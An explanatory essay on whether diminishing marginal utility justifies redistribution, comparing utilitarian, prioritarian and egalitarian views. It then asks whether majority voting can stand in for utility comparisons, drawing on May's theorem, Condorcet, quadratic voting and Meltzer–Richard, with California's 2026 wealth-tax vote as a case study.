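A utilitarian prefers the unequal distribution to everyone having 45, and is indifferent between it and everyone having 50, because who holds the utility doesn't affect the total. Prioritarians prefer everyone having 50. If everyone would have 45 instead, a prioritarian who uses a square-root function is indifferent, and one who uses a logarithmic function chooses equality. An egalitarian sees something good in equality in both cases, though a large enough gain in total wellbeing might outweigh it.

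Prioritarians and egalitarians disagree about the move from the second row to the last, in which half the population falls from 80 to 20 and nobody gains. Prioritarians consider this worse in every respect, while egalitarians consider it better in one respect, because the gap has disappeared. Many philosophers have found this implication decisive against egalitarianism, an argument Parfit called the levelling-down objection. Egalitarians can reply that they don't recommend the change, since losing so much wellbeing is obviously worse overall. Their view only requires them to believe that the old distribution was unfair in some way.

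Prioritarians have a different difficulty. Suppose Abel and Beth can each have a wellbeing of 45 for certain, or can toss a coin that gives one of them 80 and the other 20. The toss gives each an expected wellbeing of 50, and MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that both prefer it. A logarithmic prioritarian who looks at the outcomes must refuse, because someone ends up with 20 however the coin lands. Adler accepts this result, which is less odd than it sounds because we know in advance that one of them will do badly, even if we do not know which. But the prioritarian overrules both people's preference to protect a loser who agreed to the risk.

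Prioritarianism also requires more measurement than adding utilities does. Adding requires only that gains and losses be comparable, but a prioritarian has to know how well off people are and, when using the square root, where zero lies. If we move the zero point so that everyone's wellbeing is 20 higher, the average square root becomes 8.06 for the equal distribution and 8.16 for the unequal one, so the two no longer tie and the unequal one ranks higher. Robbins's doubts therefore apply to prioritarianism at least as much as to Pigou's sum.

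All three views support the £1,000 transfer if the person with less money is also worse off. They differ on people like Sen's disabled person, who is worse off but gains less from each pound.

### What people's reactions to these examples show

Many people feel that everyone having 45 is better, and philosophers often treat such reactions as evidence against utilitarianism. Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, tested where the reaction comes from. Participants judged how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were, and gave less weight to differences near the top of the scale. They also rated the utility of each outcome. Greene and Baron then described the distributions by these ratings instead of by dollars or years. The ratings already reflected the falling value of money, yet participants discounted the high ones again, to an equivalent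 degree. In one experiment they did the same with gambles, showing caution about utility as well as money.

Greene and Baron conclude that people overextend a sensible rule of thumb. A tenth coat is worth less than the first, and people assume that each extra unit of wellbeing is also worth less than the one before. If they are right, someone who dislikes the 80/20 distribution may be imagining the poor with 20 units of money rather than 20 units of wellbeing.

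MacAskill and colleagues try to remove the confusion by restating the example in money. In their unequal society, half the people have incomes of $50,000 and half have $10,000. In their equal society, everyone gets $13,500. The choice no longer seems obvious to them. But these figures imply an η of about 2.6, higher than most of the estimates from happiness surveys. On Bernoulli's curve, everyone in the equal society would have about $19,600, nearly double what the poorer half gets in the unequal one, and equality looks more attractive again.

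A prioritarian can also object that Greene and Baron assumed what they needed to show. Participants judged how good a distribution was, and prioritarians recommend giving less weight to utility at the top when making that judgment. Calling this an error presupposes that every unit of utility should count the same. The match between how participants discounted utility and how the value of money falls is better evidence of confusion, since a separate concern for the worse off would produce that match only by coincidence.

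*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) reports a British experiment that helps to separate the explanations. The researchers described five lives to 300 people, who typically rated them 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10 for satisfaction. Participants chose between one of these lives for certain and a gamble on a better or a worse one. They then chose as policymakers between giving everyone the same life and giving some people a better one and others a worse one. Excluding choices that involved death, the median participant gave a step down 2.2 times the weight of a step up in their own life, and 4 times the weight when the steps fell on different members of society. About 79 percent were averse to risk for themselves and 87 percent to inequality, whatever their politics.

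Participants may have been averse to personal risk only because the lower steps on the scale are bigger, which a utilitarian can accept. Their aversion may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the first gamble offered even odds, and a participant who was indifferent but declined it would count as averse. Neither point explains why 73 percent were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, since the lives and the odds were the same in both tasks. Those participants may have cared about the people who would lose, or they may have been more careful with other people's lives than with their own.

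So the reaction against the 80/20 distribution is weaker evidence than it first appears, but it is still evidence. Caviola and Greene claim that psychology can cast doubt on some intuitive arguments against utilitarianism, not that it can show that utilitarianism is correct. Utilitarians rely on intuitions too, such as the belief that everyone's happiness counts equally.

### Transfers between countries

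If everyone's wellbeing counts equally, it should not matter which country the recipient of the £1,000 lives in. A recipient abroad might live on what £900 a year would buy in Britain, which is close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. The table shows how much utility this recipient gains for each unit the giver loses.

| Transfer of £1,000 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From £200,000 to £20,000 | 3.1 | 9.7 | 95 |
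| From £20,000 to £900 | 3.8 | 14.6 | 222 |
| From £200,000 to £900 | 12 | 149 | 23,000 |

On Bernoulli's curve, sending the money abroad does about fifteen times as much good as giving it to the poorer person in Britain. Total wellbeing would rise even if all but £5 were lost on the way. Prices are also usually lower in poor countries, so £1,000 would probably buy more than is assumed in the table. Supporters of redistribution within Britain may find the second row less welcome, because the person on £20,000, who received the money in every earlier version of the example, now has a stronger reason to give than the person on £200,000 had to give to them.

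Comparing the wellbeing of people in very different societies is harder than comparing that of two Londoners, but the ratios are large enough that the conclusion holds even with a good deal of error. The evidence also supports giving to people in poorer countries, since the gifts in Dwyer and Dunn's experiment added three times as much happiness there as in the richer ones. Aid can be stolen or prop up bad governments, so it matters how it is given. Direct payments to poor households avoid some of these problems.

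Governments do not act as if they accept this argument. Britain plans to spend 0.3 percent of its national income on foreign aid from 2027, compared with the roughly 10 percent it spends on social security at home, including pensions. Caviola and Greene describe how people everywhere favour their own group, and feel more obliged to rescue a child drowning in front of them than one in a distant country. They think this tendency is partly innate, which explains it but does not justify it.

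There are better defences of putting fellow citizens first. Citizens obey the same laws, pay into the same schemes and depend on one another's work, so they may owe each other things they do not owe strangers. A state that forces people to pay taxes may also owe them a justification that it does not owe outsiders. But these arguments rest on membership and reciprocity, so someone who uses them to keep the £1,000 in Britain has given up the idea that the money should go wherever it adds most to total wellbeing.

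## Deciding by majority vote instead of by measurement

People who disagree about utility, desert and rights still have to live under one tax system. Even if they never agree on how to measure what a pound is worth to each of them, they might agree on a way to decide, and the obvious one is to vote. Each voter only has to know which policy they prefer, without estimating η or the ratio between two people's units of satisfaction. The state then moves £1,000 from the rich to the poor if and only if most people want it to.

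This reply could mean that a fair vote settles what a society should do, whatever happens to total wellbeing. It could also mean that voting is a way of measuring which policy produces more total wellbeing. These claims are independent. Someone can think that the losers of a referendum ought to obey the result and also that the result made the country worse off.

### May's theorem

In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May worked out what distinguishes majority rule from other voting rules. Suppose there are two options, x and y, and each voter prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent. A voting rule turns these preferences into a win for x, a win for y or a tie. May set four conditions for such a rule.

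1. The rule gives exactly one result for every possible set of preferences.

2. The result depends on how many people hold each preference, not on who they are (anonymity).

3. If every voter's preference is reversed, so is the result (neutrality).

4. If x is winning or tied, and one voter moves towards x while nobody else changes, then x wins (positive responsiveness).

May proved that simple majority rule meets all four conditions and that no other rule does. Anonymity means that only the number of voters on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, reversing everyone's preference leaves them equal, so neutrality requires a tie. Positive responsiveness then makes x win as soon as it has one more supporter than y, and each further supporter keeps it ahead. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority to raise taxes is not neutral, because it favours the existing tax. Giving graduates extra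 votes would violate anonymity.

Arrow's theorem needs at least three options, so it does not apply here. But May's framework leaves out intensity, because a vote records only which option the voter prefers, if either. If we knew everyone's gains and losses on a common scale, a rule that added them up would also treat people alike, treat the options alike and respond to every change in someone's favour. May's theorem picks out majority rule only from the rules that ignore how much people care, so it gives no reason to ignore intensity when we know it.

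### Why a vote might have authority

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses the term "the circumstances of politics" for situations where people need a common course of action but disagree about which one to take. They disagree about justice as well as about their interests, so telling them to follow the correct theory of justice won't settle the dispute, because each side thinks it is already following it. Waldron argues that majority decisions respect people in this situation because nobody has to pretend to agree, and each person's opinion gets the most weight it can have if everyone's counts equally.

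The American philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can see for themselves. People are biased towards their own interests when they judge other people's, and they know little about lives unlike theirs. If a panel of economists set taxes by adding up utilities, the people who lost could not tell whether the panel had counted their interests properly. If taxes are decided by majority vote, they can see that they have an equal vote. Someone who defies the result of the vote because they trust their own judgement more is putting that judgement above everyone else's. Christiano argues that, by the same principle, a majority has no authority to take away a minority's votes or basic liberties, or to leave people without an economic minimum.

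This is a good answer to anyone who would like to impose the utilitarian optimum by decree, but it is less clear why the procedure has to be majority rule. The philosopher David Estlund has pointed out that a coin toss is fair too. Waldron can reply that the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. But drawing one ballot at random and doing what it says would give every opinion the same weight, and every extra supporter would improve an option's chances. A lone dissenter among 100 voters would then get their way one time in a hundred. Most of us would object that this disappoints the other 99, or that the 99 are more likely to be right, but both objections are about results rather than the fairness of the procedure.

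Voting also requires people to compare one person's utility with another's, unless they vote only for what benefits themselves. But an advantage of voting is that each voter can rely on her own comparison without getting anyone else to accept it.

### When the majority and the total agree

Suppose 100 people vote on a policy that would make 51 of them better off by 1 unit of utility each and 49 of them worse off by 10 units each. If everyone votes in their own interest, the policy passes, even though it produces a total gain of 51 and a total loss of 490, a net loss of 439. This can happen because each person gets one vote, regardless of how much they stand to gain or lose.

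More generally, let s be the share of voters who gain, g their average gain and l the average loss of everyone else. The policy passes if s is more than half. It raises total utility if

s · g > (1 − s) · l.

So the vote and the total agree whenever the average stake is the same on both sides. They can also agree when the losing side has more at stake on average, if the majority is large enough.

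| Share who gain | Total rises as long as the losers' average stake is less than |
|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 times the winners' |
| 60% | 1.5 times |
| 75% | 3 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 99 times |

A very lopsided vote is therefore some evidence about the total, and a close one is almost no evidence. But to know that the average stakes are similar, we have to compare different people's utilities, which the vote was supposed to let us avoid.

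Differences in how strongly people feel may even out over many votes, since a person who hardly cares about today's issue may care a great deal about tomorrow's. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor showed in 1969 that majority rule gives people the best chance of getting their way if they are as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it. That assumption is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about future votes, but it is a poor one for taxes on the rich, because most people have a fair idea which side they will be on for the rest of their lives.

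Votes could be better evidence if people voted for the policy they thought would produce more total wellbeing, instead of the one that served their own interest. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 that supports this. Suppose 101 voters choose between two policies this way, and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 84 percent of the time, and with 1,001 voters it is right 99.9 percent of the time.

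Condorcet's theorem assumes that there is a right answer, so it doesn't help anyone who thinks that comparisons between people are meaningless. If each voter has only a 45 percent chance of being right, the theorem implies that the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. The theorem also assumes that voters make independent mistakes, which is not true of voters who read the same newspapers and watch the same advertisements. We usually can't tell from a ballot whether the voter was thinking about everybody's wellbeing or about their own bank balance.

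### Trading votes and buying them

Vote trading lets people act on how much they care. Suppose three villages, Ashby, Barton and Corley, vote on whether to build a road in each of them. A road gives its own village 5 units of utility and takes 2 from each of the others. Each road would raise total utility by 1 but loses by two votes to one. If Ashby and Barton agree to support each other's roads, both pass. Ashby and Barton each gain 3 units and Corley loses 4, so the total rises by 2.

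Now suppose a road is worth only 3 to its own village. Each road would lower the total by 1, but Ashby and Barton still gain 1 each from the same deal, while Corley loses 4. If similar deals get all three roads built, every village is 1 unit worse off than with no roads. William Riker and Steven Brams described this paradox of vote trading in 1973. People who trade votes consider only their own gains and losses, so trading can raise the total or lower it.

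The economist Glen Weyl proposed a more systematic method called quadratic voting. In the version that he and Steven Lalley analysed, people buy votes, and v votes cost v² pounds. The first vote costs £1, the second another £3 and the third another £5. The price of a little more influence is roughly 2v, so it rises in proportion to the number of votes someone has already bought. If an extra vote raises the chance of winning by p, and winning is worth £W to a voter, she buys votes until

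2v = pW, or v = pW/2.

Someone with ten times as much at stake therefore buys ten times as many votes. If a pound were worth the same to everyone in the example with 100 people, each of the 49 losers would buy ten votes for every vote a winner bought. The policy would fail by 490 to 51, as it should.

But W is an amount of money. If two people on Bernoulli's curve have incomes of £200,000 and £20,000 and would gain the same utility from winning, the richer person is willing to pay ten times as much and so buys ten times as many votes. Suppose they vote on the £1,000 transfer. The richer person would pay about £1,000 to prevent it and the poorer person about the same to get it, so they buy equal numbers of votes and tie. If £100 is lost in the transfer, the poorer person would gain only £900 and so loses the vote by ten to nine, although the transfer would give the poorer person nearly nine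 times as much utility as it would take from the richer one. Buying votes with money therefore brings back the Kaldor–Hicks test, in which every pound counts equally.

In *Radical Markets* (2018), Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner avoid this by giving everyone an equal budget of "voice credits" to spend across many issues. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried it in 2019, with 100 credits each, to decide which bills to fund. A member could cast ten votes for one bill or five votes for each of four. This shows what matters most to each person, but it gives everyone the same total influence, which makes it another form of normalisation. A person whose life depends on several issues gets no more credits than someone with mild opinions about all of them. If there is only one issue, everyone spends their whole budget on it and casts the same number of votes, as in an ordinary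 majority vote.

### Why a majority might vote to redistribute

In 1981 the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard explained how a majority could support redistribution without anyone considering total utility. In their model the state taxes all income at a single rate t and pays everyone the same grant. If no money is lost in the transfer, a person with income y pays ty and receives t times the mean income, ȳ. Their net gain is t(ȳ − y), so everyone with an income below the mean gains. In practice the median income is below the mean, because a few very high incomes pull the mean up, so more than half of the population would gain.

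These voters do not want a tax of 100 percent, because taxes shrink incomes. As a simplified version of the model, suppose that a tax at rate t raises only t − t²/2 of the mean income. An eighth of the revenue is then lost at a rate of 25 percent, and half is lost at 100 percent. A voter with income y does best when

t = 1 − y/ȳ,

or when there is no tax if their income is above the mean. Take five voters with incomes of £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £100,000, which average £40,000. Their preferred rates are 75, 50, 25, 0 and 0 percent. The voter in the middle prefers 25 percent, and a majority prefers this to any other rate, because the two poorer voters side with her against a lower rate and the two richer ones against a higher rate.

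The tax raises her income from £30,000 to £31,250. She votes for it whether the extra £1,250 adds a lot to her wellbeing or a little. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on η, although the tax rate that would produce the most total utility depends heavily on it, even if all five voters have the same curve.

| η | Rate the majority chooses | Rate with the highest total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
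| 1 | 25% | 31% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% |

When marginal utility is constant, the majority votes for a tax that lowers total utility, because average income falls from £40,000 to £38,750. When marginal utility falls quickly, the same majority redistributes too little to maximise total utility. How people vote on redistribution is therefore not evidence of whether marginal utility diminishes.

Meltzer and Richard thought their model could explain why governments grew as poorer people gained the right to vote. Thomas Husted and Lawrence Kenny found support for this in 1997. Welfare spending rose when American states abolished the poll taxes and literacy tests that had kept many poor people from voting.

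Comparisons between countries fit the model less well. In a 2000 study of 79 household surveys from 24 democracies, Branko Milanovic found that countries with more unequal incomes before tax redistributed more to the poor. But the model is about the voter in the middle, and the evidence that middle-income groups gained more in unequal countries disappeared when Milanovic left out pensions. In 2015 Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracies collect more tax as a share of their economies, but found no robust effect of democracy on inequality. In the United States, the gap between mean and median income has grown since 1980, while the top rate of federal income tax has fallen from 70 to 37 percent.

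Part of the explanation is that people misjudge their place in the income distribution. Guillermo Cruces and colleagues surveyed households in Greater Buenos Aires and told some of them their true position. Those who had overestimated their position then wanted more redistribution. Poorer people also vote less often in many countries, and Loukas Karabarbounis found in 2011 that redistribution in rich countries fits a model in which a group's political weight rises with its income. Voters also care about fairness, and elections are about many things besides tax. Self-interest does seem to push many people below the mean income towards redistribution, as in the model, but the model poorly predicts how much redistribution a country will have.

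### Majorities that go round in circles

The result is stable because Meltzer and Richard's voters choose a single number. If voters could decide exactly who gets what, no result would be stable. Suppose Ivy, Jack and Kim vote on how to divide £100, and each wants as much as possible.

| Current division (Ivy, Jack, Kim) | Loses to | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | (60, 0, 40) | Ivy and Kim |
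| (60, 0, 40) | (0, 45, 55) | Jack and Kim |
| (0, 45, 55) | (50, 50, 0) | Ivy and Jack |

Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle. A majority can vote down any division, because two people can always take the third's share and split it. Even equal shares lose to (50, 50, 0), though they give the highest total utility if the three people are alike and marginal utility falls. On Cramer's square-root curve, equal shares give a total of 17.3, and each of the three divisions in the cycle gives about 14.1.

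The winner therefore depends on when the voting stops and who sets the agenda. A chair who wants (0, 45, 55) can first hold a vote between (50, 50, 0) and (60, 0, 40), then put the winner against (0, 45, 55). Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when a decision has several dimensions, someone who controls the agenda can usually reach almost any outcome through a series of majority votes.

Riker concluded in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that we cannot treat election results as the will of the people, and that the real value of voting is that it lets us remove bad rulers. Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's historical examples in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that most of the supposed cycles in them had not occurred. Real tax votes also seldom divide a sum among named individuals. Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that cycles can even be useful, because today's losers keep taking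 part if they have a chance of breaking up the winning coalition.

Mackie and Miller give good reasons not to despair of democracy, but the example still shows that majority votes can't all measure utility. If each winning division had a higher total utility than the one it beat, (50, 50, 0) would have a higher total utility than itself.

### Exploiting a minority

In 1959 the economist Gordon Tullock described a hundred farmers who vote on repairs to the roads to their farms. Suppose each repair costs £100 and is worth £60 to the farmer whose road it is, so no farmer would pay for one alone. A coalition of 51 farmers can vote to repair their own roads at everyone's expense. The bill is £5,100, or £51 per farmer. Members of the coalition gain £9 each, the other 49 farmers lose £51 each, and together the farmers are £2,040 worse off.

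James Buchanan and Tullock developed the point in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by asking what voting rule people would choose for their constitution before knowing which side of future votes they would be on. Requiring a larger majority makes a decision less likely to harm you, but reaching agreement takes more time and bargaining. People would choose the majority that minimizes the combined burden of expected harm and decision-making, which need not be half plus one. They would probably require a larger majority for decisions that could take a great deal from someone.

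The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar objection to progressive taxes in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). If everyone pays the same rate, a majority that raises taxes on the rich also raises its own. If rates rise with income, the majority can impose a burden on a minority without sharing it, and Hayek could find no principle for deciding how high those rates should go. He rejected diminishing marginal utility as a basis for one because economists had given up comparing people's utilities. He suggested capping the top rate of direct tax at the share of national income that the government takes in all taxes. He did accept public support for people who could not provide for themselves.

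Hayek's supporters tend to underrate a drawback of requiring larger majorities. If it takes two thirds of the votes to abolish a privilege, 34 percent of voters can keep it even though it harms everyone else. Such a rule protects whoever benefits from the existing law, whether or not the law is fair. Buchanan and Tullock's own approach also allows for redistribution. They recognised that people who did not know how rich they would be might all agree to it in advance, as a kind of insurance against being poor.

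It also matters which minority loses. George Stigler argued in 1970 that public spending mainly benefits the middle classes and that both the rich and the poor pay for it. He called this Director's law, after his colleague Aaron Director. For example, 60 households with £40,000 each could vote to take £600 from each of 40 households with £10,000, and gain £400 each. On the logarithmic curve, the poor households would lose about four times as much utility in total as the majority gained. If the same majority took £600 from each of 40 households with £200,000, its total gain would be about five times their loss. Under Hayek's objection, both votes are the same abuse of power. To say why the first is worse, we have to compare how much the losers are harmed.

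Rich minorities also have defences that poor ones lack. They can move away, and they can pay for a campaign.

### Two taxes on the Californian ballot

On 3 November 2026, Californians voted on a tax on wealth and a tax on high incomes. Proposition 40, the wealth tax, would have made billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026 pay a one-time tax of 5 percent of their net worth, according to the California Secretary of State. It would have applied to a few hundred of the state's nearly 40 million people, based on the count of billionaires in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026). The health workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly to replace federal healthcare funding that the state is losing.

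Proposition 3 concerned higher income tax rates that voters first approved in 2012 as a temporary measure. The California Secretary of State's *Prop 3* explains that the rates apply to people who earn more than $371,000 a year, roughly the top 2 percent of taxpayers, and would have expired in 2031. Making them permanent preserves $5 billion to $15 billion a year in revenue. Supporters argued in the voter guide that this would protect schools and healthcare "without raising your taxes".

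Voters approved Proposition 3 and rejected Proposition 40, the wealth tax. The count was 52.8 percent against and 47.2 percent in favour when the Associated Press called the wealth tax result on 9 November, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). The secretary of state has until 11 December to certify the final figures (CalMatters, *Live California election results*, 2026). Voters also passed Proposition 42, which bans wealth taxes, with 51.3 percent.

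Two earlier votes make the pattern clearer.

| Measure | Who would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 55 (2016) | People earning over $250,000 | Approved, 63.3% to 36.7% |
| Proposition 30 (2022) | People earning over $2 million | Rejected, 57.6% to 42.4% |
| Proposition 3 (2026) | People earning over $371,000 | Approved |
| Proposition 40 (2026) | People worth over $1 billion | Rejected, 52.8% to 47.2% |

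If votes followed the marginal utility of money, the two taxes on the richest people should have been the most popular. Both failed, while the taxes that reached further down the income scale passed. Californians are unlikely to think a dollar matters more to a billionaire than to a surgeon, so they must have voted for other reasons.

Simple self-interest does not explain the results either. Almost every voter would have owed nothing under the wealth tax, so in Meltzer and Richard's model nearly all of them should have supported it. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports an Associated Press poll of voters. About half of those with household incomes under $100,000 said they supported Proposition 40, while closer to six in ten of those with higher incomes said they opposed it, though hardly any of them would have had to pay. The difference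 by age was larger. Most voters under 30 were in favour, and about seven in ten of those aged 65 and over were against.

Opponents argued that billionaires would leave California. This worried many people who had nothing against taxing the rich, because the state relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, had started cutting ties with the state before the vote. Governor Gavin Newsom and several of the Democrats' usual allies argued that a one-off tax would not solve the state's budget problems. One voter, auto glass technician Robert Swonger, told the Associated Press that he would like billionaires to have less money, but added, "I don't believe taxing them out of existence is going to work."

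Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes. California Voters Sent Mixed Signals With Ballot Measures* (2026) collects political analysts' explanations for the defeat of Proposition 40, the billionaire tax. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, attributed it to the decision to put nearly all the money into healthcare. Schools and other services would have received little of it, but would have lost funding if billionaires had moved away and stopped paying income tax. Mark Baldassare, who directs surveys at the Public Policy Institute of California, thought the taxes that passed showed a preference for taxes that "somebody else" pays, though this applies even more to the billionaire tax. Others thought voters were confused because billionaires had paid to put two rival measures on the ballot to block Proposition 40.

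Most of these reasons concern the fifth premise of the redistribution argument, that transfers do not shrink the total too much. Swonger could accept everything Bentham and Pigou believed about the value of a pound and still vote no because he expected the tax to fail. Another voter could doubt that utility can be compared at all and still vote yes because she thinks billionaires underpay. People with opposite beliefs about utility can cast the same vote, so we cannot infer from the result which belief is true.

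The vote also does not show whether the tax would have raised total wellbeing. With 52.8 percent against, the total could still have risen if supporters had, on average, more than about 1.12 times as much at stake as opponents. Someone who might lose their health cover has far more at stake than someone who merely dislikes the idea of a wealth tax. But if the tax had driven away the people who fund the state's schools, many voters on both sides would have been worse off than they expected. The count also leaves out children and others who could not vote, some of whom depend on the healthcare that the tax would have funded.

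Support for the measure fell by six points in the last two months of the campaign, turning a narrow lead into a defeat. Voters heard more from both sides in that time, but nobody's capacity to benefit from a dollar changed much. Hwang puts the cost of the campaign against the tax at $378 million, more than ten times what the tax's supporters spent. Brin alone gave more than $100 million to the main opposition committee.

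The vote settled the law for now. Supporters who are sure that the tax would have done good still have to accept that it lost, and the union says it plans to try again in 2028, although Proposition 42 may hinder that. Christiano wants citizens to have equal means of influencing a decision as well as equal votes, so someone who follows him might think that the result has less authority than its margin suggests. There is nothing wrong with winning through better arguments. But a billionaire can spend $100 million on a campaign with little effect on his own wellbeing, and a nurse who cares just as much about the outcome cannot. The richer side can therefore appear to care more, as it can when votes are bought for money.
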